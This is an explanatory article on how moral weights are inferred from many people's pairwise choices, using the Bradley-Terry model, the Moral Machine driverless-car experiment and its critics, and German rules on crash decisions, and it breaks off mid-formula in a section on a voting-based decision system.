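# Inferring moral weights from many people's choices, and what happens to minority views

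## How moral weights are inferred from choices

Many moral decisions require weighing several considerations. A doctor deciding which of two suitable patients should receive a kidney may consider their ages and how long each has waited. One systematic method is to multiply each consideration by a weight that reflects its importance, add up the products for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. A committee of experts can set the weights, or researchers can estimate them from many people's answers to questions about which of two outcomes is better. The Moral Machine, a website that asked millions of people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, produced a well-known collection of such answers.

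People disagree about moral questions, but one set of moral weights has to cover everyone. Whether someone with an unusual moral view keeps any influence over the decisions depends on how researchers infer weights from choices and how they combine data from different people.

### A weighted sum

Suppose that the brakes of a driverless car fail, and that it can spare either three adults on one side of the road or two children on the other. An attribute is a feature of an option that may count morally. This example has two of them, the number of people spared and the number of children among them. A weight is the number that sets how much one attribute counts. The rule that turns an option's attributes into a single score is the utility function, here a weighted sum:

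score = (weight per person × people spared) + (extra weight per child × children spared)

With a weight of 1 per person and an extra 0.8 per child, sparing three adults scores 3 and sparing two children scores 2 + 1.6 = 3.6, so the car should spare the children. If the extra weight is 0.4, sparing the children scores 2.8, so the car should spare the adults. The scores are equal at an extra weight of 0.5, and any higher weight favors the children.

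Researchers who use a weighted sum also assume that each attribute adds the same amount whatever the other attributes are. The sum does not fit someone for whom age matters only when nobody has broken the traffic rules, unless the researchers add an attribute for that combination.

### From choices to weights

Few people could say how much extra weight a child should have, but most can say which of two outcomes seems better to them. Such an answer is called a pairwise choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of how developers combine human judgments, that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing it formally.

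The usual bridge from pairwise choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which economists know as the logit model. It makes the chance of choosing one option depend on the difference between the two scores:

chance of choosing X over Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y))

When two options have equal scores, the chance of choosing either one is 50 percent. A difference of 0.6, as between the children and the adults above, gives the higher-scoring option a chance of about 65 percent, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88 percent. People therefore usually choose the option with the higher score, and they deviate most often when the scores are close. The formula can also be reversed to calculate the score difference from the share of choices, since the difference is the natural logarithm of the odds.

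The Bradley-Terry model is much older than its moral uses. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the Elo system for rating chess players is closely related to it. Developers of language models now use it to train reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

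Two questions are enough to recover the two weights in the car example. If 73 percent of respondents would spare two adults rather than one, the weight per person is about 1, because the options differ by one person and ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1. If 65 percent would spare the two children rather than the three adults, the score difference is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. That difference is twice the extra weight per child minus the weight per person, so the extra weight per child is (0.62 + 1) / 2, or about 0.8.

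Real surveys contain many more dilemmas than weights, and no set of weights will exactly reproduce the share of respondents who chose each option. Researchers therefore estimate the weights by maximum likelihood. For any set of weights, the formula gives the probability of each respondent's answer. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole data set, and a computer searches for the weights that maximize it.

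According to the literature reviewed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), this procedure recovers the true scores if people answer as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. That assumption is doubtful for moral questions. The model uses one set of scores for everybody, so it treats sincere disagreement between people as random error around a shared view. Halpern and colleagues criticise the standard training of language models for treating disagreement this way.

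### What the size of a weight means

Choices determine only part of what a list of weights appears to contain. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because the formula uses only differences. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the ranking of the options either. With weights of 10 and 8, the adults score 30, the children score 36, and the car still spares the children. A person's moral priorities determine the ratio of the weights, which in this case means that being a child adds 80 percent to the weight of a life.

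The size of the fitted weights depends on how consistently people answer. O'Reilly's *Unobserved Heterogeneity* reproduces the textbook formula, in which a fitted weight equals the underlying weight divided by the amount of random noise in the answers. Suppose two respondents have the same priorities, but one is distracted and answers with twice as much noise. The attentive respondent's fitted weights might be 1 and 0.8, and the distracted one's would then be 0.5 and 0.4. A statistics handout from the University of Notre Dame explains that some convention has to fix the scale, and that changing the convention alters the coefficients but not the predicted probabilities. The ordinary logit model also treats the amount of noise as the same for everyone, but another Notre Dame handout describes an extended model in which it can differ between groups.

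This matters mainly when researchers combine different people's weights. Suppose one respondent has a weight of +1 on some attribute and another has −1, but the second answers with twice the noise. The fitted weights are +1 and −0.5, and their mean is +0.25, although the two views are equal and opposite. A group that answers in haste or reads a poor translation could lose influence in this way, whatever it believes.

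Perfect consistency causes the reverse problem. If a respondent spares the children in every dilemma, the best-fitting weight grows without limit unless the researchers impose a ceiling. Such choices break the condition that Hamilton and colleagues need to keep the estimates finite: however one divides the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other at least once.

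### How much people mind

Suppose that 60 percent of a large population choose X on one question and 40 percent choose Y. These answers are most probable under the fit that predicts a 60 percent share for X. The pooled score difference is therefore ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of X.

That number stays at 0.41 however strongly the other 40 percent object. Suppose there were a common unit of benefit and, in a population of 100, the 60 in the majority would each gain 1 unit if X prevailed, while the other 40 would each lose 5. X would then do net harm (60 − 200 = −140). If the 40 each lost only 0.1 units, X would do net good (60 − 4 = +56), even though everyone would give the same answers in both cases.

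Halpern and colleagues show that this problem arises whenever the chance of choosing an option does not rise linearly with the difference in scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Two populations can then produce identical shares and still differ in total welfare. With only one answer per person, a population in which everybody is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly into two firmly opposed camps. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) gives an example with students who ask a chatbot for advice. The pooled fit gave too little weight to a minority of low-income students who cared a great deal about information on Pell Grants, the US government's grants for students with little money.

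Collecting more information from each person helps somewhat. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person, instead of one, are enough to identify which types of people make up the population, if certain assumptions about the structure of their preferences hold. The time a person takes to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Three ways of combining people

Researchers can combine many people's choices by pooling, averaging or voting by models. In pooling, they fit one set of weights to everyone's answers at once. In averaging, they fit weights for each person separately and then take the mean. In voting by models, they also fit a model of each person, but they keep the models separate and use each one to cast a vote on the options at hand.

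These methods can disagree about the same population. In the earlier example of three adults and two children, everyone might give each person a weight of 1. If a 60 percent majority adds 0.4 per child, its scores favour the adults by 0.2. If the other 40 percent add 1.5 per child, their scores favour the children by 2.

- Voting by models spares the adults, by 60 votes to 40.
- Averaging gives an extra weight of 0.84 per child, and the children win by 0.68.
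- Pooling also spares the children, if people answer with the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The majority is close to indifferent, so 45 percent of its answers go to the children, as do 88 percent of the minority's. Together that makes 62 percent.

If everyone had answered with complete consistency, only 40 percent of the answers would have favored the children, and pooling would have spared the adults. So a minority with strong weights may do well under averaging or pooling, but the size of a weight reflects consistency as well as conviction.

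With only two options, voting by models is a plain majority vote. With more, it needs a voting rule. A common one is the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it. Suppose 60 percent of voters rank three options X, Y, Z and 40 percent rank them Y, Z, X. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) divides the points by the number of voters, which gives the following count:

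| Option | Points from the 60 percent | Points from the 40 percent | Score per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Y wins, although most people put X first. Everybody ranks Y first or second, while 40 percent put X last.

Halpern and colleagues present a proof that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks options exactly by their Borda scores, given unlimited data and a free score for each option. For the voters in the table, with every pair coming up equally often, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for Y, 1.24 for X and 0 for Z. These scores imply that 58 percent of people choose Y over X, but only 40 percent do. Including Z has reversed the ranking that the same people gave when X and Y were the only options.

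In this case the minority gets its favourite because the majority finds it tolerable. Borda scoring gives higher scores to widely accepted options than to divisive ones. Critics object that this favours bland options over distinctive ones. A minority is also unlikely to get its preferred option if the majority ranks that option last.

### Harsanyi's theorem

When every score is a weighted sum, averaging people's weights ranks the options just as adding up people's scores would. There is a well-known argument for adding up people's utilities, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. His aggregation theorem starts from individuals whose preferences, including preferences between gambles, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. The preferences of the group must satisfy the same axioms. The group must also respect unanimity, so that if everybody is indifferent between two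 prospects, the group is indifferent as well. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. (A stronger unanimity condition, under which the group prefers whatever everybody prefers, ensures that nobody counts negatively.)

Harsanyi's theorem requires utilities that measure the risks a person would accept for a better outcome. Choices between two certain outcomes don't reveal this. The distances between Bradley-Terry scores come instead from inconsistency in the answers. The theorem also doesn't specify how much each person should count in the sum. Counting everyone equally requires a common unit for different people's utilities, and no record of people's choices contains one.

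Pooling can also violate the unanimity condition. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues showing that, when the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed attributes, the pooled fit for some populations ranks one option above another even though everyone prefers the second. This can happen because the same few weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, and the weights that fit best overall may get a unanimous comparison wrong. Averaging avoids this failure as long as each person's fitted weights match their preferences.

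Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, also object that an inferred utility measures what people prefer, and that people may prefer things out of prejudice. Classical utilitarians used "utility" to mean an outcome that is valuable in itself, such as happiness. Even a perfect sum of preferences would need a separate moral argument to show that the result is right.

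### How combining can drown out a view

A moral minority is a group of less than half the population whose weights differ from those of the rest. Its influence can be seen only in disputed cases, the choices on which its weights and the majority's give opposite answers, because on all other choices it gets the outcome it favors even if it has no influence.

Under voting by models, the minority loses every dispute when there are two options and two groups whose members agree among themselves. Some alternatives to averaging have the same result. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, consider taking the median of each weight across the population and find that the majority then always prevails.

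A group can also win some disputes but fewer than its size would suggest. The benchmark here is proportional share, under which a group making up 30 percent of the population wins 30 percent of disputed cases. Feffer and colleagues show that averaging falls short of this even when everyone reports their weights honestly. In their model, two groups with unrelated weights disagree on half of all choices, and a minority of 30 percent wins about 26 percent of those disputes. It wins fewer as the groups' views move further apart. Drawing one person at random and following that person's weights would meet the benchmark exactly, though most people would hesitate to settle serious matters by chance. Not every view has a claim to its proportional share either, and few people would want to reserve 5 percent of disputed decisions for the 5 percent who wish their neighbours harm.

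A view can disappear even earlier if the model leaves out the attribute it depends on. Suppose that some respondents care only about who caused the danger, and that the dilemmas vary this but the researchers don't record it. In a model that includes only the number and age of the people spared, these respondents' answers look random. Their fitted weights come out close to zero, so their view doesn't show up in any average. If the researchers leave the attribute out of the dilemmas altogether, the respondents cannot express their view. Some people defend omitting attributes such as race. Kim and colleagues reply that leaving race and ethnicity out of the Moral Machine's dilemmas was itself an ethical choice, and that the resulting weights give neither an accurate picture of a culture nor a justified morality.

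A moral minority need not be a demographic one. People who think that age should never count could be spread across every age group, region and income bracket, and an ethnic minority may weigh lives just as everyone else does. Feffer and colleagues call their minority "disadvantaged", but their mathematics uses only its size and its moral weights. An audit comparing results for men and women, or for rich and poor, can therefore find no difference and still miss a moral minority that loses every dispute.

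### Three decisions that come before the data

Designers make several choices before anyone answers a question, including whether to use pooling, averaging or voting. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, groups these choices into three decisions, which he calls standing, measurement and aggregation.

Standing is the question of whose views count. If a car learns how to drive from its occupants, the people who breathe its exhaust have no say. Most voting systems leave out children, although about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and future generations cannot answer a survey.

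Measurement is how designers find out what those people think. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how far people discount the future, in which annual rates ranged from −6 percent to infinity, partly because the studies used different methods. He also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Her car's record of her driving would indicate that she values speed, but her answers to a questionnaire would indicate that she values saving energy. The list of attributes and the use of pairwise choices are also part of measurement.

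Aggregation concerns how to combine people's views. Baum warns that one vote per person can lead to a tyranny of the majority, but he also describes how a vocal minority taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be obscene, because Tay learned from whoever wrote to it most.

Designers have to make these decisions themselves, because the process does not exist until they do. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) agree in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, and add that the moral commitments become harder to see once they are inside a trained model.

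Comparing how strongly people hold their views is especially difficult when some of them hold what psychologists call protected values, which they refuse to trade against anything else. If one person believes that nobody may ever pollute heavily and another believes that nobody may ever restrict driving, measuring the strength of their views could produce two opposing infinite values. Designers can rule that no view has infinite strength, but Baum observes that this distorts the views of people who hold protected values.

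## The Moral Machine and its nine weights

The Moral Machine opened in June 2016 as a website that worked much like a game. Its creators, from MIT and several other universities, wanted to know what people think a driverless car should do when it cannot save everyone. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Moral Machine experiment* that the site had gathered 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. They reduced these decisions to nine numbers, one for each attribute that the dilemmas varied. Other researchers have since used the data to build a decision system for driverless cars and to model countries as groups with their own weights.

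### Thirteen dilemmas a session

In every dilemma, the brakes of a driverless car have failed. One group will die if the car stays on course, and another will die if it swerves. Each group has between one and five characters from a set of 20, which includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The visitor can choose only between these two outcomes and clicks on the one that seems preferable.

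A session consists of 13 dilemmas. The website generates one entirely at random. The other twelve focus on six attributes, with two dilemmas for each: species (humans or pets), number of characters, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. In all twelve, the website also randomizes three further attributes: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

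There are about 26 million possible dilemmas of this kind, so the 39.6 million decisions average about 1.5 per dilemma. That is too few to tell how people in general would judge a particular crash, so Awad and colleagues had to combine answers to many different dilemmas to estimate how much each attribute matters overall.

The scenarios also simplify real crashes. The car always correctly identifies who is a child and who is an executive, and the characters it hits always die. In reality, sensors can misidentify people, and people can survive being hit. None of the characters are the respondent's family or friends, although earlier work by some of the Moral Machine researchers had found that this made little difference.

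Anyone with an internet connection could take part, and the researchers did not select people to represent their countries. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies want. They suggest that the respondents resemble the technically minded people who are likely to use driverless cars first. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct the results if visitors to the site think differently from their neighbours.

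### How to compute an effect

For each attribute, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in an option's chance of being chosen when that attribute changes. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto had introduced the measure for political surveys in *Causal inference in conjoint analysis* (2014). A conjoint survey presents options that differ in several randomly assigned attributes at once, such as election candidates who differ in party, age and gender.

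Suppose respondents have given 1,000 answers to dilemmas in which a young group and an elderly group are crossing the road, one legally and the other illegally. A random draw decided which group was crossing legally, and each group did so in half the cases.

| Who was crossing legally | Answers | Spared the young | Spared the elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The young | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| The elderly | 500 | 300 | 200 |
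| Total | 1,000 | 750 | 250 |

To find the AMCE of age:

1. Calculate how often respondents spared the young group, whoever was crossing legally. This is 750 out of 1,000, or 0.75.
2. Calculate the same share for the elderly group, which is 0.25.
3. Subtract the second share from the first. The AMCE of being young is 0.50.

The same answers give the AMCE of crossing legally. Respondents spared the lawful group 450 + 200 = 650 times and the unlawful group 350 times, so the effect is 0.30.

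This simple subtraction works because the draw is random. If the young had been crossing legally in 900 of the 1,000 dilemmas, respondents with the same views would have spared them 870 times. The apparent effect of age would then have been 0.74, which includes part of the effect of obeying the law. Random assignment makes the young and elderly groups equally likely to be crossing legally, so lawfulness favours neither group on average.

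An AMCE is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. It is not a weight in a utility function. Researchers can calculate it without assuming that people add up attributes or that their errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, but it depends on what else varies in the dilemmas. Consider a respondent who always spares the larger group, and who spares the young only when the groups are the same size. This respondent's AMCE for age is 0 if the groups always differ in size and 1 if they never do. The respondent's priorities are the same in both cases, so anyone who wants to use AMCEs as the weights in a car's decision rule needs to justify that step separately.

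### What respondents preferred

The largest effect was for sparing humans over pets, followed by sparing more characters and sparing the young. Next, in decreasing order, were the effects for sparing lawful pedestrians, people of higher social status, fit people and women. The smallest effects were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

Awad and colleagues estimate the effect of age at 0.49, with a standard error of 0.0008. If each dilemma about age sets a young group against an elderly one, respondents spared the young in about 74.5 percent of cases and the elderly in about 25.5 percent, a difference of 49 percentage points.

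A separate analysis compared each character, when it appeared alone, with an ordinary adult. A girl was 15 percentage points more likely to survive than the adult. The baby was the most likely to survive, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. The cat was the least likely, and the criminal was second to last, below the dog. Being a criminal is not one of the nine attributes, so a car that used only the nine effects would ignore one of the strongest reactions the site recorded.

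An average of 0.49 is compatible with different populations. Everyone might spare the young in 74.5 percent of dilemmas. Alternatively, 74.5 percent of people might always spare the young while the rest always spare the elderly. Or 49 percent might always spare the young while the other 51 percent ignore age. In that last population, most people would give age no weight, even though the average seems to show a general preference for the young.

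The demographic data cannot show which of these is closest to the truth. Some 490,000 users completed an optional survey on their age, education, gender, income, and political and religious views. None of these characteristics changed any of the nine effects by as much as 0.1. Men's preference for sparing women was 0.06 weaker than women's, and the preference for sparing humans over pets was 0.09 stronger among respondents one standard deviation more religious than average. When Awad and colleagues split the users in two by each characteristic, both groups always favoured the same side.

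"The Moral Machine Experiment" concludes that differences between groups, such as men and women or rich and poor, are not essential information for policymakers. That is reasonable if the concern is conflict between these groups. But comparing the groups cannot detect a minority with different moral views that is spread evenly across them.

### Three clusters of countries

Geography made a larger difference. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and calculated nine AMCEs for each. They then standardised these figures, so that a country's score on an attribute measured how far it stood from the average country. An algorithm grouped the countries step by step, at each step merging the groups whose members remained most alike. Three large clusters emerged:

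- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, with the Scandinavian and the English-speaking countries forming subgroups.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America together with France and a number of territories that France once governed or still does.

The clusters differ most clearly on age and social status. The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status are much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also has stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people, and a considerably weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters have about the same moderate preference for sparing lawful pedestrians and weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

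These are mostly differences of degree. Awad and colleagues plotted the effect of age against a measure of individualism for 87 countries, and respondents in all of them favoured the young. Standardising the scores also makes every attribute count equally, so countries can fall into different clusters partly because of attributes that have little influence on anyone's choices.

Estimates from the smallest samples are also imprecise. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. If 101 people each judge two dilemmas about age, the standard error of their country's effect is about 0.06, around 75 times that of the global figure. Still, the clusters held up in several checks. For example, they also appeared among respondents who saw the pictures but never opened the written descriptions, so translation differences are unlikely to explain them.

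The preferences also correlate with other differences between countries. The table lists rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings of countries are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Countries with more of this | Have a stronger preference for sparing | Rank correlation | Number of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | larger groups | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | the young | 0.43 | 87 |
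| Economic inequality | people of high status | 0.41 | 98 |
| GDP per person | lawful pedestrians | 0.34 | 110 |
| Rule of law | lawful pedestrians | 0.30 | 122 |
| Good health and survival among women, relative to men | women | 0.29 | 104 |

Countries that differ more from the United States in culture, as measured by the World Values Survey, also tend to differ more from it in their Moral Machine answers, with a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries. Awad and colleagues take such patterns as evidence that the answers reflect something real despite the self-selected sample. Random clicking would be unlikely to produce them. But the patterns don't show what causes the preferences, and correlations of 0.3 or 0.4 leave most of the variation between countries unexplained.

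"The Moral Machine Experiment" offers two explanations for the link with inequality. People who regularly see the rich and poor treated differently may come to treat them differently themselves, or a society's general attitude to equality may shape both its economy and its people's answers. For lawfulness, the paper suggests that people in countries with weak institutions see rules broken more often and tolerate it more.

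A national average still combines everyone in the country. Someone in Japan who feels strongly that children should come first may be in a smaller minority than someone in Brazil with the same view, but neither person's view is visible in their country's score. Using a separate set of weights for each country would still leave the problem of minority views within each country.

### What the sign of an effect means

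An attribute can have a positive AMCE even when most people prefer the alternative, because the AMCE combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) proved this in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*

Imagine five respondents who judge crashes by weighted sums. Three of them give crossing legally a weight of 2 and being young a weight of 1. They favour the young, but they care more about the law. The other two give crossing legally a weight of 1 and being young a weight of −2, so they spare the elderly in every case. There are four possible dilemmas:

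| Young group | Elderly group | Votes for the young | Votes for the elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| lawful | lawful | 3 | 2 |
| lawful | unlawful | 3 | 2 |
| unlawful | lawful | 0 | 5 |
| unlawful | unlawful | 3 | 2 |

When the groups differ only in age, the young win by three votes to two. They also win three of the four dilemmas, but they receive only 9 of the 20 votes, or 45 percent, against 55 percent for the elderly. The AMCE of being young is therefore −0.10, and two of the five people have determined its sign. The average of the five people's weights is also negative, since (3 × 1 + 2 × −2) / 5 = −0.2.

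The third dilemma causes this result, because the three respondents who favour the young choose against them there to uphold the law, while the other two always side with the elderly. The two respondents' preference is more intense only in the sense that they rank age above lawfulness. They may be no more upset by a bad outcome than the other three are.

Imai's (2020) talk on the dispute, *Conjoint Controversy*, presented a similar example from an early version of Abramson and colleagues' article. Three of its five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party, but care more about party. The other two prefer any woman to any man. The AMCE for male candidates is −1/15, although most of the voters prefer a man. Abramson and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the AMCE's rule for combining preferences, a form of the Borda count.

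Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto defended the AMCE, arguing that it correctly measures how much an attribute changes an option's average share of the vote, whatever people's preferences are. They said it was never meant to identify the majority's preference. In the example above, young groups do receive 10 percentage points less of the vote than elderly ones.

They also see it as an advantage that the AMCE reflects how strong preferences are. Most voters are right-handed and might slightly prefer a right-handed candidate if two candidates were otherwise identical. But real candidates always differ in ways that matter more to voters. Counting the voters who prefer right-handed candidates would make handedness look like a major political issue, whereas its AMCE would be close to zero.

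Among the five respondents, support for the young depends on how it is measured: they receive 45 percent of the votes, 60 percent of people prefer them when all else is equal, and they win 75 percent of the dilemmas. Imai concluded that both sides agree on what an AMCE is and disagree only about which of these quantities is useful. The last two are harder to estimate because researchers must first model how people weigh the attributes. The Moral Machine has the same difficulty because it averages one and a half answers per dilemma.

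Imai also stressed that the mix of options in a survey can change the result when attributes interact. In the example, if the young and elderly groups always had the same legal status, only the first and last rows would occur and the AMCE of being young would be +0.20. If their legal status always differed, the AMCE would be −0.40. The designers' choice of dilemmas reverses the sign without anyone's opinion changing. He therefore advised researchers not to make every combination equally likely without a reason. The Moral Machine draws lawfulness at random, and nobody knows how often it differs between the potential victims of real crashes.

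A vote share suits an election, but a driverless car has to spare one group or the other. If the car always follows the sign of the AMCE, the young gain nothing from their 45 percent of the votes. For this purpose it matters more who wins each kind of dispute, which the nine effects alone cannot establish. Relying on them can overrule a majority, as it does here, or hide a minority whose preferences are weak or scattered.

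The ambiguity would remain if people ranked several options instead of choosing between two. Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026), in *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, argue that forced choices are statistically inefficient and often unlike the choices people make in political life. But they prove that the estimates from rankings are equivalent to the conventional AMCE, so researchers would learn the same quantity from fewer respondents.

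### When equal treatment is an option

Another objection is that respondents could not express some views. Someone who believes that a car should ignore gender cannot say so when the only answers are to save the men or save the women. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can give that answer.

Their first study used about 2,350 people from the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched the two populations. A randomly chosen half considered one attribute at a time and had to say which group a driverless car should kill to save the other. The rest answered the same questions but could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

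When people had only two options, 87.7 percent chose to save women over men, but when equal treatment was offered as a third option, 97.9 percent chose it. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for every other attribute except the number of people, and around 80 percent chose it for children and the elderly.

A second study, with 843 Americans, replaced the third option with a more explicit one, under which the car decides whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent). Lawfulness was the exception, as 53.1 percent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9 percent of 993 participants would rather allow on the road a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, than one that also considered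 who those people were.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues responded in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They pointed out that the first two options in the original survey contained the word "kill" and the third did not. The equal option would look less attractive if it were worded to have the car indiscriminately kill children and elderly people. Even the milder rewording in the second study reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

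They also argued that Moral Machine users could have ignored any attribute they thought should not count, and that if millions of people had ignored age, it would have had no effect. The arithmetic is right, but Bigman and Gray's gender results suggest that people don't behave this way. If the 97.9 percent who favoured equal treatment had tossed a coin when forced to choose, at most about 51 percent would have saved the women. In fact 87.7 percent did. Because people were assigned their options at random, most of those who would choose equal treatment when it is offered evidently favour women when it is not, and a forced choice makes this tiebreaker look like a moral principle.

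Awad and colleagues also had previously unpublished evidence from nine sliders, which users could adjust after the 13 dilemmas to show how much each attribute should matter. The midpoint meant equal treatment. About 585,000 users moved at least one slider. The table compares their most common slider position with the results of the Moral Machine's dilemmas and of the first survey that offered equal treatment as an option.

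| Attribute | Side favoured in the dilemmas | Sliders | Survey with equality as an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | humans | humans | not asked |
| Number | more people | more people | more people |
| Age | the young | the young | equal |
| Lawfulness | the lawful | the lawful | equal |
| Social status | higher status | equal | equal |
| Fitness | the fit | equal | equal |
| Gender | women | equal | equal |
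| Place | pedestrians | equal | equal |
| Intervention | staying on course | equal | equal |

The two methods agree more than the exchange might suggest. Results from both show that people do not want a car to consider social status, fitness or gender. Awad and colleagues accept that their dilemmas had measured a bias about status that users would probably not want a car to act on.

The remaining disagreement is mainly about age. The slider data have weaknesses here because each slider started at a position that reflected the user's earlier choices, and users had just spent 13 dilemmas choosing between people. The survey's wording was also a problem. It is therefore too early to say whether the public wants cars to favour children, but the experiments do establish that the effect of 0.49 is not enough to settle the question.

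Majority views are also at risk in this case. If the survey is right about age, most people hold a view they could not express in the dilemmas, and the resulting weight reflects how they break a tie.

### Why preferences do not settle the ethics

Bigman and Gray close with a thought experiment. If the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but few people would conclude that cars should have the same bias.

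Kim and colleagues object to leaving ethnicity out of the dilemmas. They see a problem for anyone who wants to derive a car's ethics from the choices of a culture that values an ethnic minority less. If the designers include ethnicity, the car discriminates, and if they leave it out, they are correcting the culture's weights by a moral standard that doesn't come from the culture's choices.

In the Moral Machine data, respondents in more unequal countries had a stronger preference for sparing people of high status. If cars used local weights, those in the most unequal countries would give a homeless person's life the least weight relative to an executive's.

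The dilemma arises from what philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what ought to happen purely from what does happen. Kim and colleagues illustrate it with an argument that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. The argument needs a further premise, such as that machines ought to reflect the values people actually have, but that premise would also have supported slavery in societies that accepted it. Designers can avoid this result by choosing carefully whose behaviour a machine learns from, but the machine's ethics then depend on the standards the designers used to choose.

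This is a strong objection to treating the nine effects as a moral code, but a weaker one to the more modest use that Awad and colleagues recommend. They say policymakers need not follow public opinion but should know it, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose decisions offend them. Their reason is a prediction about behaviour, which involves no fallacy.

An intermediate position is that the public is entitled to decide such questions collectively, within limits that protect individuals. This is also a moral premise, but it is more defensible than the claim that every common preference deserves to be copied. It requires someone to set the limits before counting the preferences. Kim and colleagues propose a similar division, in which ethical principles determine the conditions an action must meet, and observations of people's values and beliefs help establish whether it meets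 them.

### Limits in German law

In 2017 Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed rules that set such limits for driverless cars, and Awad and colleagues compared these rules with their results. Rule 7 gives human life priority over animal life in a dilemma, which matches the strongest preference on the site. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between potential victims based on personal features such as age. It allows, but does not require, programming cars to save the greater number. It also forbids people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who do not.

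Of the nine attributes, the ban excludes age, gender, fitness and, on any ordinary reading, social status, however large their effects on people's choices. Awad and colleagues note that the ban clashes with the public's strong preference for sparing children, and they expect a backlash the first time a driverless car sacrifices a child under such a rule. If most people want equal treatment when they can ask for it, the clash may be smaller than it appears from the dilemmas.

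The ban protects people whose lives others value less, such as the elderly or the homeless, but it does not protect minority opinions. It settles every dispute about age in favor of those who think age should not count, whether 5 percent or 80 percent of the population believes that a car should give priority to children or to the elderly.

The commission's rules were recommendations, but Germany's act on autonomous driving, which came into force in July 2021, added a binding version to the Road Traffic Act. It requires autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh their lives further by personal characteristics. A manufacturer therefore could not use a weight for age in Germany, even one estimated from 40 million choices.

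## Averaging the weights of 1.3 million people

The nine effects summarise how respondents answered, but they do not tell a car what to do in a particular crash. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, set out to build a system that could. The team included several of the Moral Machine's creators and used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 per person. They accepted that nobody can write down the correct ethical principles, and proposed that a machine should follow the combined opinion of society instead. Their method has four steps:

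1. Collect pairwise choices from many people.
2. Learn a set of weights for each person.
3. Summarise all these sets of weights in a single set.
4. Aggregate: when a dilemma arises, use the single set to predict how people would rank the options, and apply a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

The system would decide only crashes that the car cannot avoid and that the law does not settle. Noothigattu and colleagues describe the outcome as a vote, but the voting rule applies only after everyone's weights have been averaged, which removes most of the disagreement between people.

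### Fourteen answers and 23 weights

The system describes each option by 23 numbers, which record whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the 20 characters, and how many there are in total. A person's score for an option is a weighted sum of these numbers.

To connect scores with choices, Noothigattu and colleagues used the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that a person's score for an option varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve centred on the weighted sum. The person chooses whichever option happens to score higher at the time. With the amount of variation that they assumed, this gives

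chance of choosing X over Y = Φ(score of X − score of Y)

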